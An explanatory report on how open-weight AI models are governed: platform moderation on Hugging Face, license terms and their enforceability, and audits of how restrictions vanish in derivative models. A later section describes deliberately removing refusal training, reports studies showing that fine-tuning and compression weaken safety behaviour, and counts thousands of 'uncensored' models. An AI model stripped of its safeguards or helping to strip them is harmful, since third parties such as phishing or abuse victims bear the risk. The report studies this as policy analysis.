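| Private repository | Only the owner and chosen colleagues can open it | Use copies made earlier |
| Disabled access | Nobody can download the files from the Hub | Use copies made earlier |

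The company can also limit an account's interactions or suspend it. The milder measures can be quite informal. In the public thread *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*, a staff member, no-mad, requested the warning tag for one repository. Such a tag protects visitors from content they would rather not see, but it doesn't protect people whom the model's output might target, so it suits an explicit story generator much better than a tool for harassment.

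### Model hosts as regulators

A host that sets rules, investigates complaints and imposes penalties does much of a regulator's work. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), a study of Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai (a site for sharing image models), Gorwa and Veale argue that AI models are unusually hard for such platforms to govern. A model can contain content, as a video does, but it is also an open-ended tool. A moderator can watch a video and decide whether it breaks a rule, but can't see how people use a voice model, which might read audiobooks for one user and impersonate a relative for another.

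Hosts have responded with license terms, access restrictions, automated checks and public discussion of their policies. Gorwa and Veale consider these important but limited. License terms can give a host a reason to act when its own rules don't clearly apply, as when Hugging Face relied on a clause in a model's license to remove the model, which imitated Xi Jinping's voice. Automated checks work best when the problem is in the file itself. Hugging Face has partnered with a security company that scans models for malicious code, but such a scan can't detect a model that generates abuse. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, notes in its guide *Hugging Face* that users have reportedly uploaded models that can generate non-consensual material, although the company says it removes models that break its rules.

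Strict rules on one site can also move models to another. People had used Civitai to create non-consensual pornography, and in May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, the site announced a ban on models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai users organized on Discord to save the models, and that more than 5,000 ended up on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rule against non-consensual pornography plainly covers a pornographic image of a real person, but it is less clear whether the rule covers a model that could produce one. If the host waits for a forbidden image before removing a model, the harm has already happened, but banning every model of a real person would also remove some made for parody or with consent.

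Payment companies effectively regulated Civitai, and they did not need to take part in any discussion of the site's rules. Google and GitHub had put similar pressure on the face-swapping project.

A host may also have a stake in the outcome. Once Nvidia owns Hugging Face, it will be able to gate, tag or lower the ranking of models that compete with its own. It may never abuse that power, but a broad right to act against new risks would make abuse hard to prove.

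Gorwa and Veale want hosts to use this power carefully, fairly and in proportion to the risk. For developers, that would require predictable procedures. ConductAtlas finds no advance notice periods, thresholds for stronger penalties or deadlines for handling complaints in Hugging Face's policy. A developer who disagrees with a decision can write to the company's legal address or go to a certified dispute settlement body. Affected users in the European Union also have a legal right to receive a statement of reasons, but other people may see only a short notice on the disabled page.

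## How do licenses balance open use against restrictions?

A host can remove a model from its own site, but only the developer's license can bind someone who already has a copy. Developers put two kinds of terms in these licenses. Safety terms forbid harmful uses, such as writing malware. Commercial terms protect revenue, for example by requiring large cloud companies to ask permission. In 2026 Google and Meta released new models without the use restrictions they had attached to earlier ones, while the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and MiniMax added commercial terms. Courts have not settled whether either kind of term is enforceable for model weights.

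### Four arrangements, clause by clause

Developers combine licenses and policies in four main ways, and the table gives an example of each. The details for Qwen and Stable Diffusion come mostly from Chae and colleagues, and those for M3 from the license MiniMax published with the model.

| | Permissive license alone | Permissive license with a separate use policy | Behavioral-use license | Custom license with revenue terms |
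|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Gemma 4 (Apache 2.0) | Qwen (mostly Apache 2.0) | Stable Diffusion (CreativeML OpenRAIL-M) | MiniMax M3 |
| Who may use the model | Anyone | Anyone, according to the license | Anyone who avoids the listed uses | Anyone for non-commercial purposes; businesses must notify MiniMax or get its permission |
| Forbidden uses | None in the license | None in the license; the policy forbids harmful, illegal, deceptive and some high-risk uses | Harmful, illegal, deceptive and discriminatory uses, and some medical and legal ones | Five, including any military purpose |
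| What binds later users | Copies must keep the license and notices | The same; the license does not pass on the policy | Anyone who shares the model must pass on the restrictions | Copies must keep the license notice, and the bans extend to derivative models |
| What ends the grant | A patent lawsuit over the model ends the user's patent license | The same; the policy provides for warnings and removal | The developer may restrict use after a violation | No clause ends it |

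Gemma 4's Apache license grants copyright permission irrevocably, so Google could not withdraw it if it learned somebody was using the model to write malware, although criminal law would still apply. Alibaba can sanction only customers of its hosted service for misusing Qwen. Meta's license for Llama 4 is stricter than any in the table. It includes Meta's acceptable use policy, and a violation leads to termination. Termination would give Meta a clearer claim in court, but the user's copy of the model would keep working.

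### How common are restrictions?

Most popular models have permissive licenses. In their January 2026 sample, Chae and colleagues counted 307 of the 500 most-downloaded models (61.4%) as permissively licensed, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Another 89 (17.8%) had custom licenses with use restrictions, such as the Llama and RAIL licenses, and 17 (3.4%) were Gemma models, which then came with a prohibited use policy. Of the rest, 12 had other licenses and 75 stated no license.

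The 61.4% overstates how many developers chose not to restrict use. It appears to include all 96 Qwen models, whose usage policy is on a separate website. Without them, 211 models, or 42%, had a permissive license and no separate policy that the team mentions.

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reported that 12.1% of models across the Hub had behavioral-use licenses and 61.5% had open-source ones. The study covered 1.7 million repositories, but these percentages must be shares of the almost 650,000 that had a license, since 61.5% of 1.7 million would be more than a million. That is roughly 79,000 behavioral-use licenses and 400,000 open-source ones.

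The team describes the use of behavioral-use licenses as increasing, which is true of the number of repositories that use them but not of their share of licensed repositories. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by much the same team, found that RAIL licenses grew from 1% of licensed repositories in September 2022 to 10% in January 2023 and 24.0% (41,700 of 174,163) in January 2024. By 2025 the number had nearly doubled but the share had halved, assuming that the two studies defined the category in roughly the same way.

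The peak may be a poor measure of what most publishers wanted. Text-to-image models were the most common type under RAIL licenses, which the earlier study attributes to Stable Diffusion. Many of the 41,700 were probably variants whose makers kept the original terms. RAIL ranked fourth by downloads, after Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

### What developers forbid

For the 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues also collected 77 clauses from seven of the first behavioral-use licenses, including those for the language models BLOOM, Llama 2 and Falcon and the robotics platform GRID. Two researchers independently coded which uses each clause restricted, and the team reduced the 77 clauses to 22 types. Almost all the licenses restricted discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Nearly every clause prohibited a use, though some had exceptions.

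The team interviewed four developers who had chosen such licenses. One described a tension between "willingness to release assets on an open basis" and worries about how people would use the model. Model cards rarely include a developer's own account of this tradeoff between openness and safety. A roboticist wanted a ban on physical destruction, which was not needed in licenses written for text models. Another interviewee avoided modifying a standard license because users would struggle to tell two similar versions apart. The team concluded that developers should choose from standard clauses instead of writing their own.

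A 2025 paper by McDuff and colleagues describes a tool that people used to create 308 licenses between March 2024 and May 2025. Each license contained ten mandatory clauses, and users could add up to 15 more, so the popularity of the mandatory clauses reflects the tool's design. Users' choice of license type is better evidence of what they wanted, and they most often picked the version that allows only research. Many people who wanted a "responsible" license apparently also wanted to keep businesses from using their work, though the tool's records can't show whether they feared harm or lost income.

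### Why these licenses are not open source

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software, which is older than its definition for AI, prohibits licenses from discriminating against a field of endeavor, such as business or genetic research. A ban on military use or a requirement that large companies pay would break this rule. Any license the Initiative approves, including Apache 2.0 and MIT, must therefore leave out both safety restrictions and revenue thresholds.

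Under this rule, a person who combines hundreds of open-source components doesn't have to check whether each one permits use in a hospital, a newspaper or an army. The rule also prevents developers from excluding people whose work they merely dislike.

But the rule leaves a developer who is worried about misuse with a hard choice. McDuff and colleagues point out that research teams without lawyers often had to release a model with no restrictions or not release it at all. They see behavioral-use licenses as a way to avoid that choice. A license that bans surveillance gives most people more freedom than they would have if the developer kept the weights private, but less than they would have under an Apache license. A researcher can't tell from the license alone which alternative the developer was considering.

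### Why a policy next to Apache 2.0 may not bind anyone

Some developers try to avoid choosing between open use and restrictions by using an open-source license and publishing a use policy separately. Suppose Tarnwell releases Tarn-30B under Apache 2.0 and posts a policy on its website that forbids phishing. A user downloads the model from the Hub, never visits the website, and uses the model to write phishing emails. The emails are illegal anyway, but Tarnwell would have trouble suing for a breach of its policy.

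One problem is that a policy that adds duties needs the user's agreement, or at least clear notice, whereas an open-source license is a grant that takes effect without agreement. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have generally been skeptical of linked terms that the user had no reason to notice. Tarnwell's position would be even weaker if it left the policy out of the model card, as Alibaba does for Qwen.

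A user who has read the policy could still point to the license. Section 2 of Apache 2.0 gives everyone broad permission to use and change the work. Section 4 sets conditions for passing it on, such as including the license and marking changed files, but none of them prohibits phishing. Chae and colleagues conclude that this leaves no legal room for use restrictions. They also cite section 9 to show that users need not accept the license, but that section of Apache 2.0 covers warranties. This mistake, which doesn't affect their main argument, may come from confusion with section 9 of the GNU General Public License, version 3, which covers acceptance.

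Tarnwell could make people click "I agree" to the policy before downloading. That would give it a contract with those people, although they could argue that the two documents contradict each other.

### Does anyone own a model's weights?

Putting the restrictions inside the license solves this conflict but not the more basic problem that they may be unenforceable. A license permits something the law would otherwise forbid, and for software that law is normally copyright. If copyright doesn't cover weights, people may copy them without permission and ignore the license's conditions. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that weights probably aren't covered in the United States.

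People who doubt that copyright protects model weights give two main reasons. The first is that American copyright requires a human author, and the Copyright Office won't register material that a machine produced without a person's creative control. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The second is that copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are the numbers in a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

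Courts do protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that no human wrote directly. Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from compiled software because a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas no human-written version of the weights exists. This distinction seems persuasive, but Chae and colleagues still found no settled precedent in 2026.

Developers have other possible claims, but all have weaknesses. They could argue that a model is a compilation of its training data, but they mostly don't own that data. The argument would also help the authors who are suing them, because it implies that the model contains copies of those authors' work. Copyright probably protects the software that runs a model, but users can switch to another program.

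The remaining way to enforce a license is as a contract. Users who download Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official repositories must click to accept the terms, which is usually enough to form a contract, but many people get their copies elsewhere and never agree to any terms. Federal courts also disagree about whether a contract can forbid copying that copyright law allows. Under *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, an influential 1996 decision, such contracts are almost always enforceable, but courts in the Second and Sixth Circuits, and perhaps the Ninth, have become less willing to enforce them.

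Henderson and Lemley think terms that prevent competition are the least likely to survive. Llama 2's license, for example, forbade using the model or its output to improve other language models. Meta dropped that ban in Llama 3.1 and instead required developers to put "Llama" at the start of a derivative model's name.

In December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms. They thought people who used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which its terms prohibit, offered perfect test cases. Meta did send takedown notices over unofficial copies of Llama, but gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the notices. When the San Francisco city attorney sued websites over nonconsensual sexual images, the case did not depend on a developer's license. Henderson and Lemley want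 legislatures to ban harmful uses directly, so that the rules don't depend on each company's terms.

The argument that model weights have no copyright would also weaken permissive licenses. If it is right, a company could ignore the Apache license's requirement to keep the notices. That would matter little to developers who wanted people to use the model anyway, but far more to a developer that uses its license to charge for hosting.

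### What an unenforceable term can still do

Chae and colleagues accept that developers will rarely win, or even bring, lawsuits over use policies, but argue that a policy can still set shared expectations that users can apply when they report a model and hosts can apply when they remove one. Hugging Face removed the model that imitated Xi Jinping's voice on this basis, without needing a court to rule that the license clause was enforceable. A bank's legal department might also avoid a forbidden use without a court ruling, but the license won't deter a fraudster.

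A license clause is fairly weak evidence that the developer holds the value behind it. McDuff and colleagues measured how many two-word sequences different licenses shared and found some licenses that were almost identical, so a developer may have copied a ban from another license. Henderson and Lemley found that models gave medical, legal and financial advice that their developers' terms restricted. A developer that seriously wanted to prevent such advice could have trained the model to refuse.

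A license restriction is better evidence of a developer's priorities when it costs the developer money. MiniMax's ban on military use of M3, for example, may turn away paying customers, while a ban on harming children costs it nothing.

### Google and Meta switch to Apache 2.0

Google released the first Gemma models in 2024 under its own terms, which included a prohibited use policy. The terms also required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The requirement could help Google replace a model that turned out to be unsafe. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, disliked it because people often run their own model to avoid unexpected updates.

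On April 2, 2026, Google published Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, the first Gemma release with that license. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) gives autonomy, control and clarity as the reasons and says developers will no longer have to navigate "prescriptive terms of service," terms of the kind Google itself had written. The post explains what Google gained from the change but does not discuss the misuse that the old policy was supposed to prevent, so it leaves out what Google thought it was giving up. Google also acknowledges some self-interest, saying that open technology is "good for our company."

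Meta followed on August 10 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model released under "a permissive Apache 2.0 license," according to the announcement quoted in Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version*. Meta's earlier Llama models came with an acceptable use policy. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends the new model for private use on a person's own machine.

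Competition is a plausible reason for Meta's decision. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and to reassure investors. The magazine's interpretation concerns the return to open weights more than the choice of license, since Meta could have released Glimmer under the Llama terms.

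Both companies chose the Apache license for fairly small models. The largest Gemma 4 has 31 billion parameters, and Meta trained Glimmer on the output of Muse Spark, a larger model that was still proprietary. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. The license terms for a model like that would show better how far Meta has changed its mind.

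### Moonshot and MiniMax add revenue terms

Moonshot AI published Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a "modified MIT" license with one extra condition. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, an entry in the public license catalog ScanCode LicenseDB, still classifies the license as permissive, whereas Chae and colleagues call modified MIT licenses partially restrictive.

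In July 2026, Moonshot stopped calling the license "modified MIT" and added a stronger condition for Kimi K3 (Willison, 2026). A company that sells access to language models now needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. *Kimi's tightrope*, an article in Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot's published license exempts internal use and access through the company's certified partners. It requires users to obey the law but does not list forbidden uses.

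MiniMax changed its terms more often. An early license included a prohibited uses policy. The company later labeled a model in its M2 series "MIT," then "modified MIT." With M2.7, it banned all commercial use without written permission. Under M3's milder license, a business whose products earn less than $20 million a year only has to notify MiniMax and display "Built with MiniMax M3."

| Release | Safety terms in the license | Commercial terms in the license |
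|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer | None | None |
| Kimi K2 | None | Very large products must display the name |
| Kimi K3 | None beyond obeying the law | The same, and larger companies that sell model access need an agreement |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Five forbidden uses | All commercial use needs permission |
| MiniMax M3 | Five forbidden uses | Notice below $20 million in yearly revenue, permission above it |

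The licenses for K3 and M3 both set a threshold of $20 million a year, but they apply it to different revenue. A cloud company that earns $25 million a year, including $1 million from hosting the model, would need an agreement under K3's license because Moonshot counts all its revenue. Under M3's license, it would only have to send a notice and display the credit, because MiniMax counts only revenue from products that use the model. A company that earns $30 million a year from a writing app with the model built in would need MiniMax's permission to use M3. It would not need an agreement for K3, since Moonshot's rule applies only to businesses that sell access to models.

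K3's terms probably work better in practice than most safety terms, even if the weights have no copyright. The download is 1.56 terabytes, so few people can run the model themselves, and most will depend on a hosting company. These companies advertise which models they offer, so Moonshot can find them with a web search, and they have money and reputations to lose. MiniMax has no comparable way to find somebody who uses M3 at home to write disinformation.

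The wording of M3's license also favors its commercial terms over its use restrictions. American law distinguishes conditions, which limit the permission itself, from separate promises by the user. As Henderson and Lemley explain, a copyright owner can sue for infringement over a broken condition but may have only a contract claim over a broken promise. M3's license grants permission "subject to" the notice and revenue rules. It lists the five forbidden uses in an appendix that begins "You agree" and that the main text never mentions. If copyright covers the weights, a court could decide that MiniMax has a stronger claim against a company that fails to ask permission than against one that uses M3 for military purposes.

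### What MiniMax said about its license

Developers seldom explain license terms in detail, but the license for MiniMax's M2.7 caused enough anger that an employee did. In a thread on the model's page, Ryan Lee of MiniMax wrote that the company was looking for a balance between open-source values and a sustainable business. In a statement that a user copied into the thread, the company justified the terms by saying that hosting firms had served poor versions of its models, for example by compressing them too heavily, and that people then blamed MiniMax.

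This is a commercial reason, and one user sensibly replied that MiniMax could use its trademark to stop hosts from selling poor versions under its name, while leaving everyone else free to use the weights. Trademark law would also address the problem even if copyright doesn't cover the weights.

Other users worried that they couldn't use M2.7 to fix a bug in Linux, because companies would later run the corrected code on commercial servers. The license restricts commercial use of the model and "any derivative work," but doesn't make clear whether a derivative work includes code the model writes. Henderson and Lemley think a model's developer generally has no copyright in its output. That would make the fear exaggerated, but a careful programmer might still choose another model.

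Lee also disclosed "real internal disagreement over whether this project should be open-sourced at all" and said the license was the best result he could get. He warned that a backlash would make it harder to argue for the next release. He had an obvious interest in calming the critics, but companies rarely admit such disagreement in public. If his account is right, the company would not have published the weights without the restrictive license. M3's milder terms may be a response to the complaints, though its license does not explain them.

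### Dating a license change

Researchers can check such accounts against the repository's commits. MiniMax's *Update LICENSE*, the commit that relabeled the M2-series model, replaced the line "license: mit" in the README file with three lines that set the license to "other," named it "modified-mit" and linked to the full text on GitHub. The user accounts MiniMax-AI and rogeryoungh appear on the commit, and researchers can use its number, 39, to find the proposed change and any discussion of it.

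A researcher can date the change by finding the first commit with the new terms in the histories of both the README and the license file, then confirm the old terms in its parent, the version just before it. The change is commit c1be0dc, and its parent is 9354a5c. The README's history is not enough in this case because the README links to the current license text on GitHub, which MiniMax could rewrite without leaving any trace on Hugging Face. The researcher therefore needs GitHub's history too.

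M2.7's license also exists in two versions. The copy a user pasted into the discussion thread has no paragraph on personal use, while ScanCode LicenseDB's copy, *minimax-non-commercial-2026*, expressly permits personal use, including coding and developing applications. MiniMax may have added the paragraph in response to the complaints. The two copies don't establish which version came first, but the commit history could.

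The public also may not have been able to see a change on the date it was committed, because developers often prepare a repository privately and open it on release day. In the M2.7 thread, a user linked to a commit saved six hours before the release, containing a license they considered much more reasonable. Another user observed that this file was no longer in the repository and concluded that its terms had never applied. The commit shows that somebody at MiniMax had drafted milder terms that day, but not who rejected them.

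## What happens to restrictions when a model is copied or modified?

Many restrictive licenses require people who share a model to pass on its restrictions, but most people who build applications on those models don't. They nearly always publish the application under MIT or a similar license, which mentions none of the forbidden uses. It is less clear how often this breaks the model's license, and researchers can seldom tell why developers do it.

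### From Tarn-30B to a chat program

Suppose Tarnwell has kept its original license for Tarn-30B, which bans using the model to design weapons and requires anyone who shares a modified version to include the ban. It has also posted a use policy on its website, reported its phishing tests in the model card and trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

Ewa, a developer in Kraków, gets access to the gated model and fine-tunes it on Polish customer-service conversations. A hobbyist compresses her version by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, so it fits on a laptop. A student then writes a chat program that loads the compressed model, and publishes the code on GitHub.

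| | Ewa's fine-tune | The hobbyist's compressed copy | The student's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Ewa picks Apache 2.0 from the menu | The hobbyist copies Ewa's label | The student adds an MIT license |
| Use policy | Ewa's card has no link to it | No link | No link |
| Risk section | Ewa's training software writes a new card without one | The card lists only file sizes | The program has no model card |
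| Refusal training | Fine-tuning may weaken it | Compression may weaken or strengthen it | The program's instructions may weaken it, or a filter may add protection |

The student could read the compressed model's whole page without learning that Tarnwell had banned anything, and the gate is gone too. Nobody in this example meant to remove a restriction. Ewa could have kept the license by copying one file. Keeping the risk section would have taken more work, because she would have had to repeat Tarnwell's tests on her version.

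Testing a model's safety once may not be enough, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the new data is harmless, and the size of the effect is hard to measure reliably. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports experiments with 150 fine-tuned versions of two models. Safety scores varied, often substantially, even between versions that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training.

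*Safety Direction Adapter* compared seven public derivatives of one small model with the official version. Six did worse on tests of harmful requests, by 1 to 14 percentage points, and one did 6 points better. The score fell most for a model whose developer had trained it on a content-safety dataset and mentioned safety in its model card. In a second model family, the average score on harmful requests did not fall, but the derivatives refused more harmless requests. Compression usually makes a model less safe, according to the research summarized in *Silent Alarm* (2026), but it can also strengthen refusals by accident.

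The cards of derivative models rarely mention safety. *Safety Direction Adapter* collected 2,688 derivatives of four small models and kept the 1,298 whose cards used common words for fine-tuning or safety. A language model judged that 1,067 of these cards documented the model's task, 362 the training data and 147, or 11%, anything about safety. Even 11% may be too high, because the paper's list of models for testing counts a card as having a safety note if it says that the maker removed the refusals.

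In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied family trees among 1.86 million models and found that a derivative's model card was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically." A short card is fine if it links to the parent's and describes what changed, but software that writes a card during upload can't determine whether the new model still refuses to write phishing emails.

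### How an audit traced licenses into applications

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what happens at the last step. The researchers collected metadata on 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets, then chose the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes and searched GitHub for Python files containing the models' names. Because a name may appear only in a comment, they used a program to convert each file into a syntax tree, a structured version of the code without comments, and search it for any of about 11,000 known patterns for running a model.

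This left 136,375 repositories that used 6,999 models. The findings about applications therefore rest on about 7,000 fairly popular models, not on 1.6 million. (The paper gives 136,375 repositories both before and after the syntax check, so it is unclear how many false matches the check removed.)

The team took each model's license from its tags on the Hub and used scanning software to find the licenses in each GitHub project. They sorted hundreds of license names into categories, including permissive, non-commercial, copyleft (which requires modified versions to keep the same terms) and machine-learning licenses, such as the RAIL and Llama families.

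Their rule engine treats a license as a set of permissions, duties and prohibitions, and reports a conflict when one license requires something that the other prohibits. The team began with an existing table of which software licenses are compatible, added the official rules for Creative Commons licenses, and worked out rules for machine-learning licenses by reading them. The rule that matters most for the results came from this reading, and it requires an application to include the model's original terms even if the application's own code has a different license. For each linked model and application, the engine looks up both licenses and reports whether they are compatible.

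If the student had loaded Tarn-30B directly and published the program with only an MIT license, there would have been a conflict under this rule, because the MIT license doesn't include Tarnwell's ban. Adding Tarnwell's license file next to the MIT one would have met the requirement.

The engine flagged license conflicts in 128,568 of 362,424 links between models and applications (35.5%). In 84.9% of the flagged links, the model had a machine-learning license and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of links from models with machine-learning licenses led to an application that also had one. The engine found at least one compatible license for 86.4% of the conflicts, so most of the developers could have kept the model and changed their application's license.

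Jewitt and colleagues say the flagged applications relicense the models under permissive terms, but this is doubtful for many of them. Code that loads a model by name normally downloads the weights from the Hub, so the application's repository need not contain a copy. The student's MIT license covers the student's code. Whether the student also had to include Tarnwell's terms depends on whether Tarnwell's license applies to programs that merely load the model.

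The share of links flagged for license conflicts depends heavily on the choice of rules. Jewitt and colleagues' own engine flagged 35.5%, while a compatibility table from the European Union flagged 3.2% and one from an earlier study flagged 1.1%. Jewitt and colleagues explain that the European table leaves out machine-learning licenses. That is a real gap, but it also means that most of the 35.5% depends on rules the team wrote itself. Without the conflicts between machine-learning and permissive licenses, their engine would have flagged about 5%.

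The figure is still good evidence that restrictions stop being visible to users. Someone who installs the student's program will see the MIT license and have no reason to suspect that the model inside it came with a ban.

### Four other counts

Derivative models give better evidence of broken license terms, because a fine-tuned model contains an altered copy of the original weights. Laufer and colleagues found that the license differed in 14.98% of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models. Some of these changes were to stricter licenses, but most were to looser ones. The team put the 20 most common licenses in the order that best fitted the direction of the changes, and 84% of the changes followed that order. The Gemma, Llama and RAIL licenses were mostly near the beginning, while Apache 2.0 came later. The Gemma license of the time required people who shared a derivative to supply a copy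 of the agreement, yet when the license changed, it was most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, a February 2026 audit by Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, checked for the license text and copyright notice that permissive licenses require people to pass on. Of 4,077 models labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, 95.8% lacked the full license text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a notice. Of 16,408 applications, 74.2% had both. Even when a model had both, only 5.75% of its links to applications preserved the notice. The team warns that users of a model without these files may not have the permission indicated by its label, which puts them at legal risk. These licenses never banned harmful use, so the missing files don't remove such a ban.

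*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 91,067 of them (39.2%), a dataset or model with an unknown license led to a model or application with a definite one. ImageNet-1K, a widely used set of images, has no declared license, yet 208 models that list it as training data have definite ones. The top 10% of datasets with unknown licenses account for 89.5% of the changes from unknown to definite between dataset and model.

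However, the study's "unknown" category includes licenses tagged "other," so a custom license like Tarnwell's would fall into it even though anyone can read it. The team acknowledges that its count may therefore be too high.

Among the study's 87,639 chains with a recognized license at every stage, 37.5% lost at least one license category. Machine-learning licenses carried over in 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of 321 applications that used the code-writing model StarCoder and had a known license, 314 had dropped StarCoder's license category.

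In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report conflicts in 52% of 68,778 chains, the highest share, because their rule is stricter. They flag any license that is more permissive on some point than the one before it in the chain. For example, they count an MIT-licensed application that uses an Apache 2.0 model as a conflict, although the other teams treat both licenses as permissive.

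| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 audit | Links from a model to an application with an incompatible license | 35.5% of 362,424 links |
| Laufer and colleagues | Derivative models whose license differs from the parent's, in either direction | 14.98% of 320,065 pairs |
| Jewitt and colleagues, permissive-washing audit | Models labeled permissive that lack the full license text | 95.8% of 4,077 models |
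| Jewitt and colleagues, laundering study | Chains in which an unknown license leads to a definite one | 39.2% of 232,270 chains |
| Wang and colleagues | Chains with at least one conflict under a strict rule | 52% of 68,778 chains |

These percentages can't show whether drift is getting better or worse, because each has a different numerator and denominator. Popular models also have a large effect on any count of links or chains. A thousand applications that use the same Llama model count a thousand times, although Meta wrote only one license.

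### Why the terms disappear

Some developers drop a license because they can't find it. Jewitt and colleagues' permissive-washing audit found that only 7.1% of models on the Hub list their training datasets and 29.6% name a base model, although some of the rest don't have one. If Ewa doesn't mention Tarn-30B, the hobbyist won't know to check its license. But missing metadata can't explain the chains that lost a restriction even though every stage had a recognized license.

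The design of the two websites probably explains much of the missing license text and copyright notices. GitHub projects conventionally include a separate license file, while Hugging Face asks publishers to fill in a field on the model card. The permissive-washing audit also checked 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organizations, including Google and Microsoft, and only seven had both the license text and a copyright notice. These companies know what the Apache license requires, so they are unlikely to have omitted the documents out of ignorance. However, habit may matter as much as website design, and the audit can't separate their effects.

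It is more plausible that developers don't know what behavioral-use terms require. Wang and colleagues read 171 license discussions on model pages and found that 21% were questions about what the terms allowed, compared with under 4% of 337 discussions on GitHub. Developers also respond to copyleft, which programmers have known for decades. In the 2025 audit, copyleft licenses made up 6.3% of the licenses in GitHub projects, but 25.3% of links from copyleft models led to copyleft projects. For machine-learning licenses, the corresponding figures were 0.2% and 0.4%, so using a model with such a license barely affected which license a developer chose. Some of these developers may have read the terms and concluded that they didn't apply to application code.

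Contacting developers can separate ignorance from disagreement. Wang and colleagues reported 60 conflicts to active, widely used projects, all of which a developer could fix by changing or clarifying a license. Developers confirmed 11 and had fixed eight of those, denied nine, and had not answered the other 40. Those who fixed a conflict had probably not noticed it, or had not thought it worth their time until someone complained. Those who denied one disagreed with the team's reading. The motives of those who did not answer are unknown.

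Convenience and deliberate removal are the hardest explanations to test, because a developer who ignored the terms to save time or attract business users leaves the same MIT license file as one who never read them. These audits mostly compared licenses at a single point in time. Commit histories could help, since a student who included Tarnwell's license and later deleted it must have known about it. Deliberate removal of a model's refusals is easier to see, because people who do it often advertise it in the model's name.

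### The argument over removing refusals

People who loosen a model's refusals often complain that the original refuses too much. A nurse asking about fatal doses or a novelist planning a murder scene may get no answer. They also appeal to user autonomy. A word processor doesn't refuse to type a threat, and they think an adult who runs a language model at home should have the same control over it.

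They also object to who chose the refusals. Chae and colleagues cite criticism that private companies unilaterally set the norms for using their models. Sometimes it isn't clear which company chose a refusal, because developers often train a model partly on another model's output. Chae and colleagues point out that people who later work with the model can't tell whether its refusals came from that output. The company that publishes a model may never have decided on some of its refusals. Other refusals seem to protect a government rather than any potential victim, such as the ones on censored subjects that Perplexity trained out of DeepSeek R1.

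The main reply is that many refusals protect people who never use the model. Autonomy is a good argument for letting people take risks with their own lives, but it doesn't justify helping them send phishing emails to a stranger or make sexual images of a classmate. The stranger and the classmate had no say in the original refusals or in their removal, so someone who publishes a model without refusals sets norms for other people as unilaterally as the company did.

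10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with refusals removed that people published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Each was recopied 2.4 times on average. The paper classified a quarter of the applications built on such models as malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning that they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A language model did the classifying, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments, so the quarter is a rough estimate.

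Over-refusal is a good reason for a narrower change than removing every refusal. The nurse needs a model that will discuss doses but doesn't need it to write malware. Removing every refusal may not even solve the nurse's problem. *Safety Direction Adapter* tested one modified model whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals, and that version accepted slightly fewer harmless requests than the original. The evidence is weak because it comes from one small model and the testers had instructed every model to refuse unsafe requests.

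It also matters whether the person publishes the modified model. If the nurse loosens the refusals on her own computer, she mostly affects her own work, but once she uploads that version, strangers can use it for fraud.

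## How do developers justify releasing or delaying weights?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. The company said it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released two larger versions in May and August while outside researchers studied possible misuse, then published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two other researchers had already trained and released a model of the same size. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and nobody could show whether the delay of almost nine months had prevented any harm.

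Developers still sometimes hold weights back, citing safety. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025, then released it with a study of what a hostile user could turn it into. The Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks in August 2026 because the model was unusually good at hacking. OpenAI published a much better case for releasing its model, although outside testers found Z.ai's model more worrying.

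### OpenAI postpones gpt-oss twice

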